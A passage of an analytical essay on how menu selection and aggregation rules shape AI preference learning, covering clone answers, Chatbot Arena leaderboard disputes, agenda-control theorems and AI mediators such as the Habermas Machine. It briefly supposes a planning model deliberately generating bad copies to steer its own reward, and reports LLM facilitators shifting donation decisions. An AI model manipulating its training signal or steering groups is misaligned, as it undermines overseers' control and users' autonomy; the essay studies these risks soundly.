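Optimization then magnifies the change. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, adding B′ puts B about 0.3 points ahead of A. With β at 10 and A and B equally likely at the start, the trained system would give A about 98 per cent of the time without B′, and B about 95 per cent of the time with it. It would almost never give B′ itself, so someone who looked only at the finished system would see no sign that B′ had decided the result.

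The copy has to be recognisably worse than B. If annotators were evenly split between B and B′, B would score 0.45 and A would stay ahead. For B to overtake A, more than 80 per cent of annotators must prefer B to the copy. But a setter who can add enough such copies can overcome a much larger majority. If 90 per cent of annotators prefer A to B and all its copies, nine copies that everyone likes less than B raise B's score to 0.91, just above A's 0.9.

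This can also happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers usually sample comparison answers from a language model, which tends to produce many versions of the same answer. The number of versions that reach the annotators may depend on sampling and filtering and have little to do with what people want. They also note that many developers first reduce each pair to the answer that most annotators preferred. The fitted ranking then depends on how many pairs an answer wins. A wins both of its pairs, so the bad copy wouldn't help B here. Some voting rules are designed to resist clones more generally.

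The example with B′ shows that the Borda rule's result can depend on the menu even when everyone is honest. The Borda rule isn't strategyproof, but the result can also depend on the menu under the median, which is. If the setter allows only caution settings of 0, 8, 9 and 10, the stakeholders at 1 and 3 do best to report 0, those at 5 and 8 do best to report 8, and the last does best to report 9. Leaving out the settings from 1 to 7 therefore moves the median from 5 to 8 without giving anyone a reason to lie.

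A setter may even see how people vote on each option before deciding whether to keep it. *The Complexity of Controlling Candidate-Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2012) describes a university department whose members rank job candidates as they visit. After each visit, the head of department sees the new rankings and can scare the candidate away, for instance by promising a basement office, though not so often that colleagues become suspicious. Under plurality voting, the head can quickly calculate whether some decision about the current candidate will guarantee an acceptable result, however colleagues rank the later ones.

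### Chatbot Arena

Companies that submit language models to Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, have been in a position similar to that of the head of department. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by Bradley-Terry scores, and the AI industry and the press follow the ranking closely.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests and 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that some providers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

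The best of several scores is likely to be partly luck. If the scores of ten versions follow a normal distribution, the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputes a claim that private testing can add more than 100 points, arguing that the figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. For ten versions, a gain of 100 points would require a standard deviation of about 65. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that it disappears as new votes arrive.

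LMArena also mentions two scores for the same model, 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points. If those are 95 per cent margins, the best of ten identical copies would score about 16 to 21 points too high. That is far less than 100 points, but it could change the order of closely ranked models until more votes came in.

New votes correct for luck but not for the other effects of selection. A provider that tests 27 versions can release the one whose answers visitors like best after a short exchange. According to The Decoder, LMArena considers it good if testing helps providers meet the preferences of millions of people. This is a reasonable defence if the votes measure what people want from a model over time, but the GPT-4o update showed how misleading quick approval can be. The model on the ranking may also differ from the one people can use. In a statement quoted by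 Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that its listed Llama 4 model was customized for human preference. LMArena then added the publicly available version.

Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. Models from OpenAI and Google had a daily share of up to 34 per cent, ten times the highest share for a model from the research institute Allen AI. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, and having this data can help a provider train for the ranking. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the site itself.

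Another part of the dispute comes from different definitions of "open". LMArena objects to a figure of 8.8 per cent for open models and puts their share at 40.9 per cent. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9 per cent covers only fully open-source models. They attribute another 29.7 per cent to models with downloadable weights, for a total of 38.6 per cent, which is close to LMArena's figure.

The operator had also removed 205 of the 243 models from the contests without announcing it, while its official list of retired models named only 47. Arena now adjusts its scores to account for some pairs meeting more often than others, but this doesn't correct for which models are included. In the example with B′, annotators compared every pair equally often, and the extra answer still changed the winner.

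Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and they acknowledge that the project began when one of them seemed to appear too rarely. LMArena denies favouring large companies and says it tested nine unreleased Cohere models in early 2025, more than it tested for OpenAI or xAI.

The operator has since adopted some of the study's proposals. Under the rules that Arena (2026) publishes, a model tested before its release has only a preliminary score until it collects enough new votes, and a public list records the retired models. Once the site starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and the site must publish the score. But a provider can still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published and for a fixed limit on private versions, for example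 three at a time, but Arena's rules allow as many as its system can handle.

### Whether strategic voters can resist

Sincere voters are predictable, which helps a setter who knows their preferences. One could therefore argue that strategyproofness makes agenda control easier by encouraging sincere voting, and that strategic voters would resist such control better.

Strategic voting doesn't help against a single proposal, but it can help in a series of votes. Even if each vote is between two options, an early vote affects which options meet later. In the cycle of a, b and c, suppose b meets c first and the winner meets a. If everyone votes sincerely, a wins, which is the worst result for the voter who ranks the options b, c, a. If she instead votes for c in the first round, c beats b and then a.

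When voters think ahead, the setter needs a different order of votes but can still get the same options. To get a, the setter puts a against c first and keeps b for last. If a wins the first vote, it will beat b, but if c wins, it will lose to b. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between a and b, and a majority prefers a.

With more options, voters who think ahead can sometimes limit the setter's power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) describes Shepsle and Weingast's 1984 result that a setter who must fix the list of proposals in advance can get only options that the starting option doesn't *cover*. Option x covers option y if a majority prefers x to y and every option that beats x also beats y.

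Ali and colleagues illustrate this with four options. The setter ranks them w, x, y, z, and the starting option is z, the setter's worst. One set of voters that fits their example is this:

| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | z, w, x, y |
| 2 | x, y, z, w |
| 3 | y, z, w, x |

Voters who judge each proposal on its own will accept y in place of z, then x in place of y, and then w in place of x. The setter gets w, although all three voters prefer z. If the voters think ahead and the setter has to fix the proposals in advance, the setter cannot get w, because z covers it. The best the setter can get is x, by proposing x first and y second. A majority prefers z to x, but the voters know that keeping z in the first vote would lead to y in the second. Because a majority prefers x to y, x passes.

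This protection disappears if the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. The next table shows the final result for each current option and number of rounds left, assuming everyone thinks ahead.

| Current option | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |

In the last round, the setter proposes their favourite among the options that can beat the current one. With three rounds left and z as the current option, the setter proposes y. If the voters accept y, the final result will be w. If they reject it, z remains with two rounds left and the final result will be x. Voters 1 and 3 foresee both results and prefer w to x, so they accept y.

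Ali and colleagues call a problem *manipulable* if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. They prove that if a problem with m options is manipulable, everyone has strict preferences and there are at least m − 1 rounds, the setter always gets their favourite, whatever the starting option. If the problem isn't manipulable, the setter can't get their favourite from some starting options. In the standard model, where options are points in space, problems with three or more dimensions are almost always manipulable.

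The caution scale isn't manipulable when the setter wants 9, because 5 is a Condorcet winner and no majority would leave it for a higher setting. But this protects the stakeholders only if they can reach 5. With a fallback of 1 and settings in steps of 0.1, the result is 8.9 regardless of the number of rounds or how far ahead the stakeholders think. A setter who starts from 5 may do better by combining caution with other decisions. Ali and colleagues point out that adding issues, even ones already settled as the setter wishes, can make a problem manipulable. Adding payments between the participants always makes it manipulable, and under majority rule the setter then needs only three rounds.

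Strategic voters therefore have an advantage over sincere ones mainly when the setter has to fix the agenda in advance. A setter who adapts can win over voters who think ahead with the same proposals that work on short-sighted ones. Strategic voting also requires people to know one another's preferences, which a panel of annotators probably doesn't. Even experienced politicians may seldom manage it. Bredereck and colleagues cite a study of the Norwegian parliament in which voters very rarely got a better result by voting insincerely.

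The theorem assumes that only the setter can make proposals and that voting ends after a known number of rounds. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which the group can always reconsider and the setter has much less power. A setter can therefore gain by inventing a deadline, and a product's release date would work well as one.

Making the setter publish the agenda in advance can help or harm the voters. In the example with four options, it changes the result from w to x, which voter 2 prefers but voters 1 and 3 don't. Ali and colleagues also change the majorities so that the setter can't improve on x. A setter who adapts then gets only x, but one who can commit to proposing w first and y second gets w. The voters accept w because they know y will follow if they refuse. Without that commitment, they could safely reject w, since the setter would then prefer to propose x instead of y.

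## Tools that make the result less dependent on the menu

An agenda setter would have much less power if adding or removing a losing option never changed the rule's result. Under such a rule, adding B′, a bad copy of answer B that the trained system almost never gives, would not have helped the setter get B chosen.

### Losing options that change the result

No reasonable rule has this property for all preferences. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, prove this for elections in which candidates decide whether to run. In the version where candidates don't vote, the theorem covers rules that pick one winner, without using chance, from any group of candidates on a fixed list of at least three. Voters may hold any strict ranking, and the rule must meet three conditions:

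- The winner depends only on how the voters rank the candidates who are running.
- If every voter ranks the same running candidate first, that candidate wins. This is *unanimity*.
- When everyone on the list runs, no candidate would prefer the result of dropping out. This is *candidate stability*.

Any rule that meets all three is a dictatorship whenever everyone on the list runs, or everyone but one.

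The theorem also applies to answers on a menu, even though answers have no preferences about which of them wins. A candidate ranks herself first and may rank her rivals in any order. If a losing candidate's exit would change the winner from x to y, she might prefer y and drop out. A stable rule must therefore keep the same winner whenever a single loser leaves, whether a candidate withdraws or an agenda setter removes an answer.

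One example shows the conflict for rules that use majority voting when only two options remain. Suppose majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Whichever option wins, a majority prefers one of the others to it, and that other option wins if the third is removed. For instance, if a wins, removing b makes c win.

*Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice* (Ehlers and Weymark, 2001) gives a short proof for all other rules. It first shows that an option x₂ can't win if everyone prefers some x₁ to it. Suppose x₂ did win. It still wins if a third option, x₃, is taken off the menu. Moving x₃ to the bottom of every ranking makes no difference while it is off the menu. When x₃ is put back, the winner is x₂ or x₃, because any other winner would also have won without x₃. Repeating this with x₄, x₅ and so on never makes x₁ the winner, yet it leaves x₁ at the top of every ranking, which contradicts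 unanimity.

The rest follows from an extension of Arrow's theorem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a rule is a dictatorship if it chooses consistently from different menus, ignores absent options and never picks an option that everyone likes less than another. David Grether and Charles Plott extended this to rules that only have to handle large menus. Stability implies the consistency that their version requires.

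Like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this theorem leaves only dictatorships when there are three or more options. But Gibbard and Satterthwaite consider changes to one voter's report on a fixed menu, while Dutta and colleagues consider changes to the menu when voters' rankings stay the same. Protection against one kind of change doesn't guarantee protection against the other. For example, a rule that made one voter the dictator on the full menu and another the dictator on every shorter menu would be strategyproof on each menu, but removing a losing option could change the result.

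Restricting preferences also makes the result less dependent on the menu. On the planner's caution scale, 5 is a Condorcet winner, so under majority rule it still wins if the agenda setter removes any other setting. In the earlier example, the agenda setter had to leave out 5 itself to move the median to 8, and stability does not protect against removing the winner.

### Independence of clones

A rule may still resist particular kinds of change to the menu. Nicolaus Tideman proposed one such condition, independence of clones, in 1987, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) restates it. A set of options are *clones* if no voter ranks an option outside the set between two of them. A rule is *independent of clones* if removing one clone never changes whether a given option outside the set wins, or whether the winner comes from the set.

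Two options are clones if every annotator ranks them next to each other, even if one is better. B and B′ are clones, although everyone prefers B to B′. The Borda rule isn't independent of clones, since adding B′ turned a win for A into a win for B.

The instant run-off is independent of clones. It repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places and passes each of that option's votes to the voter's next remaining choice. When it drops a clone, the votes go to another clone, so the clones keep their combined support until only one is left. With A, B and B′ on the menu, B′ has no first places and drops out, and A beats B by 60 to 40.

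Options that aren't clones can still change the result. Suppose 100 stakeholders choose among three caution settings for the planner.

| Number of stakeholders | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 40 | 2, 5, 9 |
| 35 | 9, 5, 2 |
| 15 | 5, 2, 9 |
| 10 | 5, 9, 2 |

The setting of 5 has only 25 first-place votes, so it drops out, and 2 then beats 9 by 55 to 45. Without 9 on the menu, 5 would have beaten 2 by 60 to 40. An agenda setter who wants very little caution can therefore get it by adding a very cautious option.

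### Giving similar answers less weight

Tideman's definition uses complete rankings, but reward learning uses noisy comparisons between answers that are rarely exact copies. Procaccia and colleagues therefore ask for *robustness to approximate clones*. If a new answer is close enough to an existing one, the two must receive nearly the same reward, and adding the new answer must barely change any other reward.

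They show that the standard method fails this test even with an exact copy. In their example, 40 per cent of annotators tend to rank three answers a, b, c, 30 per cent c, a, b, and 30 per cent b, c, a. The table gives the share of comparisons each answer wins, counting an answer's comparison with itself as half a win.

| Answer | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average | Average with a copy of c added |
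|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The copy makes b the winner, because b does well against c and now meets it twice.

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. The designer first turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts lie close together. An answer's weight w is the share of the whole space that lies closer to it than to any other answer on the menu. The designer then multiplies each comparison's term in the Bradley-Terry sum by the weights of both answers, and adds a weighted penalty for large rewards. The fitted rewards rank the answers by

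Σ w(y) · P(x preferred to y),

where the sum runs over every answer y on the menu. If a, b and c start with a third of the weight each, c and its exact copy share c's third. The three averages stay at 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47, and a still wins.

The weights shift a little when the copies are approximate. In another of the paper's examples, the space is a unit square and the answers lie at three of its corners.

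| Answer's position | Weight | Weight after adding (0.9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The new answer takes most of its neighbour's weight. The pair's combined weight rises only from 0.375 to 0.42, and this increase shrinks as the two answers get closer together.

The guarantee assumes enough data to know how often each answer beats every other. It also assumes that annotators' rewards vary smoothly with the embedding, so annotators value answers with close embeddings almost the same. The bad copy B′ breaks the second assumption if the embedding treats a spelling mistake as a tiny difference. Suppose A has half the weight, and B and B′ have a quarter each. The weighted average is 0.55 for A and 0.575 for B, so B still wins. The method protects against copies that add no information, but not against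 a copy that everyone can see is worse.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the request "Describe Paris". The language model gpt-4o-mini wrote answers that focused on food, art or romance. It also simulated three types of annotator, whose tastes formed a cycle like the one in the table of win rates. The first set of 1,000 comparisons used only these answers, and a second set of the same size also included answers about restaurants, which are similar to those about food. With the standard method, adding the restaurant answers changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art, while with the weighted method the averages hardly changed.

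The test used no human annotators, and the researchers told the model which topics to write about. They say that answers to the plain request might not fall into such distinct groups, and that their study doesn't show how often clones cause problems in practice.

Whoever chooses the measure of similarity can also influence the result. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance and space of possible answers. Suppose one measure places a, b and c on a line from 0 to 1, at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. Each answer then has a third of the weight, and a wins. If another measure places them at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and b wins by 0.53 to 0.51. Changing the measure therefore produces the same averages as adding the copy of c did, without any addition to the menu.

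Weighting answers by the size of the region they represent also gives the agenda setter a new way to influence the result. An answer unlike all the others represents a large region, so it gets a large weight and beating it counts heavily. The setter could add an unusual answer that the setter's favourite beats easily and the main rival doesn't.

### Maximal lotteries

A rule that may use chance doesn't have to pick one option from a cycle. The *margin* of option y over option z is the share of people who prefer y minus the share who prefer z. A lottery p, which gives each option a probability of winning, is *maximal* if for every other lottery q

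Σ p(y) · q(z) · margin(y, z) ≥ 0.

The sum runs over all pairs of options. The condition means that if we draw one option from p and one from q, on average at least as many people prefer the option from p as prefer the option from q. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery picks it with certainty.

In the cycle from the table of win rates, a beats b by about 28 percentage points, b beats c by 28, and c beats a by 10. The maximal lottery gives a and c about 42 per cent each and b about 15 per cent. Adding an exact copy of c splits c's 42 per cent between c and the copy and leaves the chances of a and b unchanged.

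Approximate copies can have a large effect, however close they are, as Halpern and colleagues note. Suppose 51 per cent of people, or even 50.1 per cent, prefer the copy to c, and the two do equally well against a and b. The copy then takes the whole 42 per cent and c gets nothing. A setter who wants some minor feature in the final answer can therefore add it to a version that people like very slightly better. Unrelated options can also lose probability if there is a tie. If a and b are the only options and are tied, every lottery between them is maximal. Adding a copy that ties with a and narrowly beats b reduces b's chance to zero.

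*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the idea to training. The developer trains the system by comparing its answers with those of other versions of itself, rather than by fitting a reward, and aims for a policy that no other policy beats on average. The menu is then whatever the system can produce, so an agenda setter chooses fewer of the options. But the developer still has to predict which answers people would prefer, and those predictions are based on comparisons that somebody selected.

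Maximal lotteries aren't strategyproof when there are three or more options. They always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, and none of the rules that Gibbard's 1977 theorem shows to be strategyproof does that.

### Drawing one voter at random

*Random dictatorship* draws one voter, with an equal chance for each, and selects her favourite option. It is strategyproof because a voter's report matters only if she is drawn, and then reporting honestly gets her the option she likes best.

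The rule also keeps a clone set's total chance of winning the same when someone adds a clone. A voter whose favourite was in the set still has her favourite there, and every other voter's favourite stays the same. With A, B and B′ on the menu, A keeps its 60 per cent and B its 40 per cent, however bad the copy is.

More generally, adding an option can't increase any other option's chance of winning, because voters can only switch from their old favourites to the new option. But a setter can still increase an option's chance by leaving others out. With the earlier menu of 0, 8, 9 and 10, two of the five stakeholders pick 8, so the draw gives it a 40 per cent chance, compared with 20 per cent on the full scale.

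The main drawback of random dictatorship is that it never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose each of the five stakeholders has a different favourite plan, which she values at 1, and all five share a second choice, which each values at 0.9. Each values every other plan at 0. Random dictatorship gives each stakeholder an expected value of 0.2, although all five would prefer to get the shared second choice for certain.

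On the caution scale the loss is smaller. The result is on average 3.36 points from a stakeholder's best point, compared with 2.6 under the median. But the planner also has a one-in-five chance of running at 1, which four of the five stakeholders consider too low. If the developer makes a new draw for each request, a view held by only 1 per cent of voters determines about 1 per cent of the answers. That may be welcome for writing style but dangerous for safety rules.

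### Approval voting and fixed grades

Under *approval voting*, each voter says yes or no to every option, and the option with the most approvals wins. Hemaspaandra and colleagues let the election chair change the list of candidates as well as add or remove voters. The chair may want to make a favourite the sole winner or to stop a disliked candidate from being the sole winner, but can't delete the disliked candidate.

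| Chair's method | Can it make a favourite win? | Can it stop a disliked candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates | No | Yes |
| Deleting candidates | Yes | No |
| Preliminary round in which ties eliminate all who tied | Yes | No |
| Preliminary round in which all who tied advance | No | No |

A candidate's number of approvals doesn't depend on who else is running, so adding rivals can't make a losing candidate win, and deleting rivals can't make a winner lose. The entries for the preliminary round show that the treatment of ties matters. Suppose two candidates have five approvals each and the chair's favourite has three. If the chair puts those two into a preliminary round where ties eliminate both, the favourite wins.

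Where the table has a "yes", the chair can also quickly calculate how to do it. Approval voting therefore doesn't stop a setter from removing every option that is more popular than its favourite.

Removing a losing option never changes an approval winner. This partial protection is consistent with the theorem of Dutta and colleagues, because the theorem covers rules that use only rankings, and approvals contain more information. Two people may rank the options identically and still approve different ones.

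The protection depends on Hemaspaandra and colleagues' assumption that a voter approves the same options whatever else is on the menu. Real people may instead judge an option by comparing it with the others. For example, each of the five stakeholders, with best points at 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9, might approve every setting on the menu except the one she likes least.

| Menu | Approvals for 5 | Approvals for 8 | Approvals for 10 |
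|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 | 3 | 2 | – |
| 5, 8 and 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Adding 10 makes 8 look tolerable to the stakeholders at 1, 3 and 5, so 8 wins with everyone's approval. The setter has made a favourite win by adding a different option, which would be impossible if approvals of the existing options stayed the same when the menu grew.

Asking annotators to rate each answer separately, instead of comparing two, may make their ratings less dependent on the menu. It probably won't remove that dependence, because an annotator who has just read ten poor answers may well approve a mediocre one, so whoever chooses the order can influence the ratings.

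### Free nomination

None of these rules can choose an option that isn't on the menu. When the planner ran at 1, the setter won a majority vote for 8.9 because nobody else could propose 5. If any stakeholder may nominate a setting and the rule elects the Condorcet winner, one nomination of 5 is enough to defeat 8.9.

Free nomination also lets people other than the setter manipulate the result through the menu. In the instant run-off among 2, 5 and 9, the 40 people who want 2 gain from having 9 on the menu, and under free nomination they can put it there. The 35 people who want 9 do better if nobody nominates it, because 2, their last choice, wins when 9 is included. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (1998), a draft of the paper on strategic candidacy, describes a 1978 result by Bhaskar Dutta and Prasanta Pattanaik that people sometimes do better by not proposing their favourite option. It also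 mentions later models in which candidates with no chance of winning run only to influence who wins.

The draft finds that, in the amendment procedure, the set of candidates who might win under some order of voting is larger when candidates can decide whether to run than when everyone has to. Letting candidates affect the menu can therefore make the result harder to predict.

The best nominations can be hard to compute. In *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules*, Schlotter and Cechlárová (2025) study elections in which each party nominates one of its members, and ask whether a given party could win for some choice of nominees by all the parties. Under the Copeland rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most one-on-one contests, this problem is NP-complete even with three voters and at most two possible nominees per party. This difficulty offers little protection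 when there are few parties and few possible nominees. Five parties with two possible nominees each can produce only 32 menus, which a computer can check quickly.

A public call for nominations might bring in thousands of proposals, many of them nearly identical. No voter could read them all, so someone would have to merge similar ones and draw up a shortlist, which would give that person much of the agenda setter's old power.

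### Statements written by a model

*Generative social choice*, which Sara Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model for this job. People describe their views in their own words, and the model writes a short list of statements to represent them. In principle, the menu is every statement that anyone could write.

Suppose 100 people are to get five statements, so that each statement should represent 20 of them. The process has four steps:

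1. The model predicts how highly each person would rate any given statement.
2. It looks for the statement with the highest possible 20th-best rating, meaning the one that 20 people would all rate as highly as possible.
3. The process assigns that statement to the 20 people who rate it highest and sets them aside.
4. It repeats the search with the people who are left.

If the model does its task perfectly, no group of 20 people can all rate some missing statement at 8 out of 10 or more while each rating the statement they received below 8. When the first member of such a group was about to receive a statement, all 20 were still waiting, so the model could have written the missing statement. It would have written a different one only if 20 people rated that one at least as highly. The first member therefore received a statement she rates at 8 or more, so no such group can exist.

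This guarantee covers statements that nobody has proposed, which free nomination cannot do. But the proof relies on the model finding the best statement and predicting ratings correctly. If the model avoids a position or underestimates how many people hold it, a group can lose its statement without anyone noticing. In 2025, Niclas Boehmer and colleagues extended the theory to models that make limited errors, with a guarantee that weakens as the errors grow. Somebody must still measure those errors, which may be larger for some groups than for others.

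People can check part of the result without trusting the model. They can rate the statements they received, and anyone can publish an alternative. If 20 people confirm that they rate the alternative at 8 or more and the statements they received below 8, they have proved that the process failed. To do this, the members of a neglected group must find one another and think of the statement that the model missed.

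The developer also still has to turn the list of five statements into a reward function. If the statements conflict, the developer has to combine them into one reward or choose between them, and so must again choose an aggregation rule, this time for a menu of five.

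## When one party holds several roles

A company that trains a language model usually recruits the annotators, chooses the prompts and picks the aggregation rule. Its model also writes most of the answers that the annotators compare, so the system being trained helps determine the options people use to judge it.

### A menu written by the system

If the developer samples the comparison answers from the current policy, an answer that the policy gives 30 per cent of the time supplies 30 per cent of every other answer's score.

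In the earlier example with B′, the bad copy of B, 60 per cent of annotators rank the answers A, B, B′ and 40 per cent rank them B, B′, A. If B′ makes up a share c of the sampled answers, A's score minus B's score is 0.1 − 0.5c. B therefore outranks A when more than 20 per cent of the policy's sampled answers are B′.

Suppose the developer trains in two rounds. In each round, it samples answers from the current policy, collects many comparisons, fits Bradley-Terry rewards to them, and trains from that policy with the optimization strength β set to 2. A comparison of an answer with itself counts as half a win.

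| | A | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers at the start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Borda score in round 1 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Reward relative to A | 0 | 0.22 | −1.13 |
| Share after round 1 | 44.5% | 51.9% | 3.5% |
| Borda score in round 2 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Reward relative to A | 0 | −0.34 | −1.68 |
| Share after round 2 | 62.6% | 37.2% | 0.2% |

The first round favours B because B′ is common. But that round nearly eliminates B′, so A takes the lead in the second round. If the developer had reused the first round's rewards instead of sampling again, B would have ended with 64 per cent.

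Here the feedback loop corrects the error, but stronger optimization could prevent the correction. With β at 30, the first round would cut A to about one answer in 560. A developer who samples four answers per prompt would hardly ever show A to an annotator, so the second round would have almost no comparisons showing that most people prefer it. Halpern and colleagues call this concentration on a few highly rewarded answers *preference collapse*. The leading answer can also keep changing from round to round if majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, so the result depends on when the developer stops.

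A feedback loop doesn't by itself give the system an incentive to manage the menu. In the first round, B′ put B ahead of A, but each B′ earned 1.35 points less than a B would have. Training counted that loss but didn't credit the system for B′'s effect on B's score, so it removed B′. A policy also can't raise its average Borda score by adding answers to its own menu. When its answers are compared with each other, every win for one is a loss for another, so the average is always 1/2.

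Selecting systems by their results over several rounds would create an incentive. A developer might start a hundred training runs and keep the ones that give B most often, which would favour runs that happened to produce many bad copies early on. A system that already favoured B and could plan ahead might also produce bad copies deliberately, which would lower its current reward. Ordinary training on the current round's rewards requires neither this kind of selection nor a system that plans ahead in this way.

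### The Habermas Machine

The system can hold even more roles when the result is a text. In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that writes statements on which people with different views can agree. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach understanding through discussion. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe it, the process has six steps:

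1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how she would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one.
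5. The participants rank the drafts that did best in this simulated election, and the system returns the winner to the group.
6. They write critiques, the system drafts and selects revised statements, and the participants vote again. Finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the revised statements won more approval than the first ones. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while those revised after the critiques gave minorities more than their proportional weight. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval.

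That finding also shows how much the result depends on the predicted votes. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), participants rank only the top four statements. Their votes can correct the system's ranking of those four, but they can't restore a draft that was left out because the second model wrongly predicted they would dislike it.

In a group of five, small errors about individuals can change the result. Suppose three people prefer draft X and two prefer draft Y, and the model predicts each person's preference correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The simulated vote picks X only about 65 per cent of the time. If the errors fall mostly on people who write in a non-standard dialect, those people lose more often, even though the voting rule treats every prediction alike. Tessler and colleagues recognise this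 danger and suggest showing people the predictions so that they can correct them.

The developers also trained both models on people's reactions in earlier sessions. The Habermas Machine is therefore an optimized system that chooses the options and casts the first round of votes on its users' behalf. Its designers chose what it should look for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Palomo Hernández that the optimization target, the training data and the aggregation method all build in a view of what deliberation is for. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* notes that a different prompt could make the same system look for points of disagreement instead.

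Participants can manipulate the machine too. It relies on them to write sincere opinions, and Tessler and colleagues accept that people who use it repeatedly may learn to exaggerate effectively. A strategyproof rule in step 4 wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because participants submit texts, which the second model turns into votes.

Scaling the process up would also let the designer choose who sits at which table. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables in ten clusters of ten, and finally combining the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, which is an advantage over one summary of 1,000 opinions, but the seating could affect the result. If each level simply followed its majority, 216 of the 1,000 people could decide the outcome, provided they were seated six to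 a table at six tables in each of six clusters. The machine is designed to find common ground rather than bare majorities, so it should be less vulnerable than this, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Evidence of steering by AI mediators

The Habermas Machine's developers checked whether any bias in its statements had shifted participants' beliefs and found no statistical relationship. A later experiment on a different kind of mediator did find an effect on decisions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) put 879 people into groups of three for five-minute text discussions about how to divide real donations, $7,200 in all, among charities. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, every group had one discussion without a facilitator, one with a language model that summarised what people said, and one with a model that asked questions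 and intervened when the discussion went wrong.

The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, perhaps because it was already high. But they changed where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one.

Nobody had told the models to favour or oppose a charity. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more legitimate by restating them neatly. This would be a form of agenda setting, because the facilitator influences the result by choosing which proposals to repeat in its summaries.

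Participants preferred having a facilitator and didn't experience it as a loss of control. Often they preferred it because it seemed to include everyone, but speaking turns were about as unequal as before, and people wrote 14 messages per discussion instead of 15. Participants would probably have voted to keep the facilitator.

The evidence for steering is weaker than the evidence for people's preferences. Parisi and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and testing nine charities with two facilitators made a chance finding more likely. The reported p-value is below 0.001, so chance across 18 comparisons is a poor explanation on its own. But people in the same group influence one another, and a test that treated them as independent would overstate the result. The experiment also had no human facilitators, who might steer groups just as much. A live chat facilitator also works differently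 from the Habermas Machine, which asks participants to vote on its drafts and never lets them talk to each other.

*Habermolt* (2026) argues that mediators such as the Habermas Machine remain limited by how much time people have to read and write, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. If one company supplied both the representatives and the mediator, it would control the preferences reported to the mediator as well as the options people choose from.

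### When the developer runs the whole process

Two published projects show how many decisions fall to a developer that asks the public how its AI systems should behave. In the first, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on a "constitution", a written list of principles, that drew on statements from the public (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants used the website Polis to vote on each other's statements and could add their own.

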